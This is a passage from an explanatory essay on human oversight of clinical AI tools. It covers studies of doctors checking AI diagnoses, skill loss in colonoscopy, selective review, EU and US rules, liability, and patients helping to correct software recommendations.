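In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu tested whether doctors check more carefully when reminded that they are responsible for the decision. On a Chinese online platform, 96 licensed doctors each diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination. For each case, the doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's, and could change theirs if the two differed.

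The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to four groups of 24. One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third, "dynamic" group got reminders of responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group got no statement about responsibility.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
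|---|---|---|
| Reminder at disagreements | 71.7% | 4 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19 points |
| No statement | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38 points |

Telling doctors at the start that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Reminding them when they disagreed with the system raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group. The reminder takes time only when there is a disagreement, and doctors who received it reported a lighter mental load than the control group.

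The equal-responsibility group's low score fits the idea that people make less effort when they share the blame, but its difference from the control group could be chance (p = 0.07). It is also odd that the dynamic group scored well above the control group while the equal group scored below it, because doctors in both groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the control group did. If GPT-5.2 was usually right, more changes should have helped both. Liu and Wu don't report its accuracy on the ten cases, which would help explain the difference, and they didn't measure how responsible the doctors felt.

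The study had only 24 doctors in each group, so its result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it. The researchers think doctors might tire of the reminders, as they do of drug alerts. A reminder triggered by disagreement between the doctor and the software will not appear when both make the same mistake.

### Training and unaided skill

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough. The doctors in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

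Changing how doctors use the tool may achieve more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier trial in which doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring, and think their step-by-step procedure explains the larger gains in their trial. But their doctors also had more practice with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

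Training had more encouraging results at Penda Health, where clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after being coached on AI Consult. But the coaching covered only one tool, and a clinician can resolve an alert without judging it correctly.

Training might also have to make up for skill that doctors lose by relying on AI. To catch a tool's mistakes, a doctor has to be able to do the task without it, and she may get worse at that with little practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with those done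 in the three months after.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the detector arrived | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of procedures | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The fall in detection from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be chance, but loss of skill isn't the only possible cause. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects what they find. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed. Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss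 of Skills in Endoscopists*. A rate below the earlier 28.4% even with AI would be expected if the doctors had got worse, were hurrying, or had patients with fewer adenomas.

The number of adenomas found per procedure fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, but the decline narrowly missed statistical significance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the lack of a significant decline is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The size of the decline weakens this common objection. The stable figure for advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, is more reassuring, but doctors found too few of them for a precise comparison.

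A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed a hospital in Yokohama for three years after it put AI detectors in half of its endoscopy rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that the study covered a single hospital and included no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the system.

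*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews randomised experiments outside medicine that give some support to the worry. Just after brief help from AI, people gave up sooner and did worse on mathematics and reading tasks. The experiments didn't show that the effect lasts.

A hospital can guard against skill loss by doing some procedures without AI, which gives doctors practice and lets the hospital measure their unaided performance. But the patients in those procedures lose the benefit of the AI. In a review of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI detectors and 36.7% without. At those rates, if a hospital did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer of those 100 patients.

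None of these studies covers the skill of asking patients questions. Doctors who receive a finished history from an AI interviewer every day might get worse at taking histories themselves, or they might spend the saved time on better follow-up questions.

### Reviewing only some cases

Selective review sends a clinician only the cases in which the software is uncertain or a mistake would be especially harmful. This saves time and can also prevent errors, because the clinician has fewer opportunities to overrule good advice.

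Take again the tool that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician who corrects 60% of the wrong recommendations she reviews and spoils 5% of the right ones:

| What she reviews | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000 cases | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| The 200 least confident, containing 80 errors | 48 | 6 | 58 |
| The 200 least confident, containing 20 errors | 12 | 9 | 97 |

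The clinician does better by reviewing a fifth of the cases than by reviewing them all if the tool is usually uncertain when it is wrong, but she gains almost nothing if it makes most of its mistakes with high confidence. In the last row, the 200 cases she reviews contain no more errors than a random sample would, and the other 80 errors reach patients without review.

The cases that software is most likely to get wrong may also be difficult for the clinician checking it, so she may correct fewer than 60% of the errors in them. Seeing the software's answer can also make her judgement worse. In the 2026 version of their chest X-ray study, Agarwal and colleagues report that AI predictions improved radiologists' assessments when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, although the AI was more accurate overall than 78% of the radiologists. A hospital that sends uncertain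 scans to a radiologist might therefore do better to hide the prediction, at least until she has recorded her own view.

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that selective review can work. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores.

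| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings are an especially useful measure because they include some that both the software and the radiologists missed. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial didn't test having the software alone check the mammograms of women with low scores.

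Most prescribing has no routine follow-up of this kind, so a confident error can go unnoticed for a long time. Amoei and colleagues suggest also choosing cases for review by other warning signs, such as citations that don't support the advice, answers that change from run to run, and rare or dangerous conditions. These signs don't depend on the model's own estimate of its confidence. AI Consult's red alerts also select cases, and Penda had to decide how many gaps in the history should trigger one.

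A missing fact often produces none of these signs, but pharmacy records might help identify patients like the woman who has stopped a blood-pressure drug. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same chart as hers, and 100 of them have stopped a drug. Suppose also that 150 of the 1,000 are late collecting a refill, including 80 of those who have stopped. Calling those 150 for five minutes each would take 12.5 hours, compared with 83 hours to call everyone. The calls could find 80 patients who don't need a third drug, but would miss the 20 who collect their tablets on time and don't take them.

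## What makes oversight meaningful, and who answers when it fails?

Hospitals won't be entirely free to decide how clinicians check software. The European Union's AI law includes requirements for human oversight, and in the United States a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the government regulates the software.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that an outside body must assess, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), classifies most clinical AI tools as high-risk.

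The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires the manufacturer to supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital also has to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

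These articles require that someone be able to oversee the system, which is easier to achieve than good oversight. Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak requirement, since even the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial did worse with flawed advice. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, the Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. It has no such requirement for treatment recommendations.

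Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the overseer to have any contact with the patient. The closest requirement is in Article 26, under which a hospital must ensure that the input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative". That would rule out feeding children's results to a tool for adults. But the record of the woman who has stopped taking one of her two blood-pressure drugs would probably pass, because it is the kind of record the developers expected. A hospital could comply with both articles and still give her a third drug. The "limitations" in Article 14 arguably include not knowing which tablets a patient takes. If so, the manufacturer would have to make this clear to doctors, but nobody would have to ask the woman what she takes.

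The duties don't apply yet. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards that manufacturers need were late. Only one of these standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025).

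The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that a product already on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't materially change. It also gives a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may matter to some public hospitals. The rules could change again before they apply, because a proposal from the European Commission (2025) to revise the medical-device rules would also amend the Act's list of regulated products.

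The July regulation also relaxed a duty that already applies. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Hospitals may welcome this. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

### The American test

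In the United States, whether clinicians can check a recommendation for themselves helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a device. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the fourth requires the developer to intend the software to let clinicians "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria. The agency issued this nonbinding guidance on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January.

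If the software passes, the clinician's review takes the place of the regulator's. But the test concerns what the software is for and how it presents its advice, so developers don't have to show that clinicians catch its errors, or even check for them. An explanation that clinicians rarely open, as in the British study of antibiotic decisions, could still help a product pass.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that developers disclose the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it requires and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. A commentary in the National Law Review adds that the software should give the clinician relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. This would help the woman's doctor if the screen listed "whether she takes both drugs" as unknown. But a developer might list only the blank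 fields, and her record doesn't have any.

Time pressure also limits oversight, since a doctor with half a minute to act can't review much. For this reason, FDA's independent-review test now takes into account whether a decision is time-critical and how far the software automates it, according to another National Law Review commentary. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". Even a non-emergency, such as a ten-minute appointment for high blood pressure, leaves little time to read about an algorithm's validation.

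The American approach depends more heavily on the clinician than the European one. In Europe her oversight will be one of several safeguards for a high-risk product, whereas in the United States software that relies on her judgement may reach her without any regulator having examined it.

### What a reviewer needs

In a 2026 commentary, which Duke Health summarises in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that putting a clinician in the loop isn't enough to make oversight meaningful. They say the clinician also needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene.

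A clinician can have the authority to object to a recommendation without the practical ability to stop it. A doctor who reviews a Utah prescription a week after the patient collected it has full authority to object, but by then the patient has already been taking the drug. A junior doctor may have the option to reject a recommendation but work under a head of department who expects her not to use it.

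Information about a system is hard to get even for software that the FDA regulates. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a review of 1,012 of the agency's public summaries of AI devices, which scored an average of 3.3 out of 17 for transparency. In another review, of 903 devices, 505 summaries reported a study of clinical performance, and only 12 of those studies were randomised. Manufacturers may have done other studies, but doctors can't use results they have no access to.

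Philosophers have studied a similar problem as "meaningful human control", at first mostly for autonomous weapons. In a well-known 2018 account, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition is that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The "tracing" condition is that one can trace the outcome to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. Such control doesn't require a person to approve every step. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a paper on the ethics of decision support, makes the same point about medicine, where rules that let a human overrule the machine at the important moments could also provide control.

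The four conditions for clinicians mostly serve tracing, because they make it fair to hold the reviewer responsible. They do less for tracking. Suppose the woman's doctor meets all four: she has studied the software, has twenty minutes for the case, is free to disagree and can cancel the prescription with one click. If the doctor has only the chart, she still has no more evidence than the software that the woman has stopped taking a drug, so neither can respond to that fact.

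This suggests a fifth condition, access to the patient. The reviewer needs a practical way to get facts from the patient, or from someone who has just spoken to the patient, before the decision takes effect.

The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases had time and could rewrite nearly everything on the screen, but several still wanted something as simple as a phone call to the patient. A hospital that used the four conditions as a checklist could approve that arrangement without noticing the problem. The conditions of time and practical ability could cover it if the hospital read them generously.

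The fifth condition shouldn't apply to every task, either. A doctor who checks an alert about kidney function needs a recent blood test, and a conversation would add little. Access matters when the right decision depends on facts the software doesn't have, as it usually does when the question is what to prescribe and whether the patient will take it.

Access to the patient isn't enough to make oversight meaningful. The Nigerian health workers had just interviewed their patients, and they rejected the LLM's helpful suggestions almost as often as its unhelpful ones. They could ask their patients anything, but they may not have known enough medicine to tell which answers mattered.

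### The complaint that doctors carry the risk

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in the BMJ (May 2026) that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. Regulators borrowed the idea from engineering, and it appeals to them because hospitals can start using a promising system sooner if a clinician will check its output. But clinicians are already caring for patients at the limits of their time and attention, and they must now also detect the errors of a system whose workings they can't inspect and judge what its output means for each patient.

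She may also be the only independent check. Toro-Tobon points out that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, that primary care doctors use general-purpose generative AI, and that both are often unregulated.

The experiments are good evidence that clinicians can't serve as a failsafe. Even with a good tool, the pathologists in the lung trial missed most of its errors. It is harder to establish that developers do less because clinicians will check, since nobody knows how much testing a company would have done otherwise. The American regulatory test does give companies a motive, because a product designed for clinicians to review may avoid FDA's own review.

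Defenders of the clinician's role can reply that doctors already supervise other people. A senior doctor answers for the work of residents and nurse practitioners without repeating every examination, and nobody says that medical schools have shifted their responsibility onto senior doctors. But a medical school and a licensing board test residents before they start, and residents are accountable for their own mistakes. The reply therefore works for software that has been through similar checks, but if anything it supports Toro-Tobon's case when the software is an unregulated chatbot.

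Another reply is that patients want a human who answers to them. Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, interviewed 58 people in the United Kingdom about a system that would warn of a relapse. One of them wanted human involvement because the program might make mistakes that "someone would have to answer for". Participants wanted somebody to tell them promptly about an error, apologise, and make sure it didn't stay on their record.

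A clinician can do those things without being good at catching errors, so they are a sound reason to keep her involved, but they don't show that her involvement makes the software safe. They also don't mean that she should bear the cost of the mistake. She could explain to the patient what went wrong while the manufacturer or the hospital paid the compensation.

The most practical reply is that institutions can supply what clinicians lack. AMIA wants oversight to cover four "loops": clinicians and patients help design the tool, the clinician reviews its output, a committee decides which tools the hospital uses and on what evidence, and someone monitors the tool's performance after each update. A doctor who sees a problem once a month might attribute it to chance, but it could be obvious to someone who sees the results for the whole hospital.

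There is some evidence that institutional effort changes behaviour. For example, Penda Health's clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching, though the coaching took staff time.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe a hypothetical clinic that buys software that outperforms humans at a task such as detecting sepsis. Because reviewing the software's output is quicker than assessing a patient from scratch, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. The doctors then have so little time per case that most of them simply accept the output. Every case still has a human reviewer on paper, but the doctors no longer have enough time, which is one of the conditions for a meaningful review. It is easy to imagine a manager making the clinic's decision.

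### Liability for following and for refusing

If a patient comes to harm, a court in most systems asks whether the doctor departed from the accepted standard of care and whether that caused the harm. Expert witnesses help the court to decide what a competent doctor would have done. The software's advice doesn't replace this standard, so a doctor can be liable for following it or for rejecting it:

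| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was wrong | She may be liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the error | The patient avoids the harm, so there is usually nothing to sue over |
| Advice was right | The decision causes no harm | She may be liable, and the advice on file helps to show that the harm was avoidable |

The two risks aren't equal, and which one is larger depends on what the software recommends. Take the endocrinologist whose AI tool flags a lump that she thinks is a harmless cyst. Suppose she sees 1,000 such lumps over her career and 20 are cancer. If she always takes a biopsy, 980 patients have a procedure they didn't need, but few will sue over a test that was reasonable to order after the software's warning. If she always trusts her own judgement, she spares those 980 patients but misses 20 cancers, each with a rejected warning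 in the patient's file. Always taking a biopsy is clearly safer for her, but whether it is better for patients depends on how harmful the biopsies and the delayed diagnoses are.

If the tool calls a lump harmless but the doctor is suspicious, she can order a biopsy anyway at little legal risk. If she relies on the tool and it is wrong, an expert witness may say that a competent doctor would have ordered the biopsy. Fear of a lawsuit therefore encourages doctors to accept the tool's alarms and doubt its reassurances, whether or not the tool is right.

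Liability gives doctors only a weak reason to look for missing information. If the woman's doctor adds a third blood-pressure drug and her pressure later drops too low, expert witnesses will read a chart that lists two drugs and a high reading, and may well find the prescription reasonable. Her lawyer could fairly argue that a competent doctor would have asked what she was taking, but the patient has to know that the question mattered to raise it. A doctor who does ask, and then decides against the third drug, needs to record why, or her better decision will look like an unexplained refusal to follow advice.

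Giorgetti and colleagues think it would often be unfair to hold the doctor solely responsible. An X-ray machine captures information for the doctor to interpret, whereas decision support does some of the interpreting and produces a recommendation that she could follow without further thought. They therefore regard the decision as joint. They borrow the term "liability sponge" from Elish and Hwang, who warned that a human supervisor can end up taking blame that belongs to the people who built the machine or organised the work. Several parties can share liability in one case, but the doctor's share may still exceed her part in the decision.

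The AI Act is a safety law and doesn't say who pays compensation when oversight fails. It may still influence the answer. Once the law names a human overseer, a court has an obvious person to ask why the error got through. But a doctor could cite Article 26 and argue that the hospital never gave her the "necessary support".

Calling the decision joint doesn't tell a court how to divide the blame, and Giorgetti and colleagues accept that nobody has worked out which factors should count. One sensible principle would be to place most of the liability on whoever could most easily have prevented the error. If the software recommended an ACE inhibitor despite a recorded reaction, liability would fall mainly on the developer, who could have added a single allergy check that covered every patient. If the doctor had forty seconds per case, it would fall mainly on the hospital. If nobody asked the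 woman about her tablets, it may fall on the doctor who saw her and didn't ask, or on the hospital that had a reviewer approve her prescription without any way to contact her.

Under this principle, a doctor who expects the developer to pay has less reason to check a recommendation, so she should probably keep some liability for errors she could have caught with reasonable care.

Liu and Liu call a choice about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities an "unclaimed decision" when nobody takes responsibility for justifying it. Penda made a decision about a threshold when it stopped AI Consult from flagging many gaps in the patient's history, but its team explained that decision publicly. Elsewhere, a vendor might set such a threshold and a hospital might leave it unchanged without either giving a reason. If a clinician then saw a green tick and missed something she would have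 learned by asking, she would be the easiest person to blame, even though somebody else had decided what the tick meant.

### The patient as a checker

The woman knows she has stopped taking one of her drugs, so she could catch the error if someone told her what the software had recommended and why. The doctor might say, "The computer suggests a third drug because two haven't brought your blood pressure down. Does that sound right?" She can answer that she has only been taking one without understanding the algorithm.

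*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* defends a general version of this idea. Discussions of AI in medicine usually limit the patient's role to consenting and stating her values and preferences. The paper draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant to argue that patients are "fellow workers" in reasoning and should help interpret the software's output. On this view, the patient contributes knowledge as well as preferences. She can help the doctor choose between good options by saying she would rather avoid surgery, and she can also show that the recommendation rests on a mistake by saying she takes one drug, not two.

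The argument is moral and doesn't establish how many errors patients would catch. They should be best at catching errors caused by missing information, which clinicians find hardest to catch. They could catch some reasoning errors too. A patient who hears "ACE inhibitor" may remember that a drug of that kind once made her throat swell, but she probably couldn't tell that a dose was wrong for her kidneys.

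Patients can't correct advice they don't know about. Article 26 requires hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only if the system's use is listed in Annex III, so the duty doesn't cover a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Under the Act's separate rule on chatbots, which has applied since August 2026, a patient should know when she is talking to a machine, but the rule doesn't cover a machine that advises her doctor. American patients seem to want to know when AI is used in their care. Liu and Liu cite a 2023 survey in which 62.7% of adults rated it "very true" that such notification was important.

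Liu and Liu also want patients to be able to challenge an output and have a human reconsider it. They distinguish this from being able to avoid the system and from having a say in how the hospital uses it. A patient might persuade her doctor to ignore a risk score and still have no influence over the score that determines her place in the queue for a specialist. They present these as proposals that still need testing.

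### Correcting a relapse prediction

The people Eisner and colleagues interviewed had thought about what correcting a system would involve. The system described to them would combine symptom questionnaires with phone or wearable data, such as location, movement and sleep, and would alert the patient, the clinical team or both if a relapse seemed likely. It was still in development, so participants had not received any alerts from it.

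Participants quickly saw that the sensors would lack context. A day at home could mean withdrawal or just a pleasant day, and a fast heartbeat could come from exercise. One participant sometimes slept until 1 pm and wasn't relapsing, "just enjoying a little break". Some suggested that the phone could ask about an odd pattern before raising an alarm. Many wanted a clinician to call them to talk about it, and several wanted a way to report false alarms so that developers could improve the algorithm.

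They disagreed about who should review the alerts. A patient's own care team would know that he likes to sleep late but might not understand the data, while a specialist monitoring team would understand the data but wouldn't know him. This is the problem of the fifth condition again. The obvious solution is for the specialists to pass doubtful alerts to someone who can ask the patient.

Correction is difficult here because psychosis can impair a person's awareness of being ill. One participant said he would explain to the doctor why an alert was wrong, then added that he might have to accept that "the computer is right". In an invented example, the system flags 100 people, 40 of whom are relapsing. When a nurse phones, 54 of the 60 who are well say they feel fine, but so do 20 of the 40 who are relapsing. Of the 74 people who say they feel fine, 20 (27%) are relapsing. A patient's denial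 therefore lowers the probability of relapse from 40% to 27%, which is useful but hardly enough to close the case.

A specific explanation would be better evidence than a bare "I'm fine." If the patient says he has started working nights, the nurse has a reason for the change in his sleep and can ask about his shifts.

Patients may also have reasons not to be candid. Some participants feared that an alert would lead to compulsory hospital treatment or a higher dose of medication, often because this had happened to them before. One worried that the system would give clinicians "ammunition", and thought it was sometimes best not to tell psychiatrists everything. Those who trusted their care team worried less about false alarms because they expected a conversation first. So a hospital that wants patients to correct its software has to make it safe to do so. If people learn that an honest answer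 can get them detained, the clinic will receive many reassuring but unreliable answers.

### Who would be left out

Participants in the study by Eisner and colleagues had to speak fluent English, be able to give informed consent and be stable enough for an interview. These requirements are reasonable for research, but a checking process that imposed them would exclude many people in the middle of a relapse, when the alert matters most.

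Liu and Liu list language, disability, digital access, geography and social disadvantage among the reasons people go unrepresented in decisions about AI. The same barriers would stop people from correcting it. The Boston study of AMIE accepted only patients who spoke English as their main language and owned a computer. A patient may depend on an interpreter to translate both the recommendation and her objection to it. An unconscious patient can't check a medication list, and someone with dementia may confirm one that is years out of date.

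A relative or carer can sometimes answer questions in the patient's place. A daughter who fills her father's pill box every Sunday knows more about his medicines than his record shows. But relatives don't know everything, and some patients don't want them involved. Participants in Eisner and colleagues' study wanted to choose who would receive their data.

Patients who can't check their records may also be the ones the software is most often wrong about. A man who hasn't been able to afford a doctor for six years has a nearly empty record, and he may also lack a computer to correct it with. If a hospital relied on patients to find missing information and had its clinicians ask fewer questions, care might improve for people who can read a summary online and get worse for him.

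A hospital could do the reverse, giving the time its clinicians save on confident, well-connected patients to those who need somebody to sit down with them. It shouldn't underestimate how many patients need this help. Nearly all the patients in the Chicago trial had help with a short questionnaire, though some could no doubt have managed alone.
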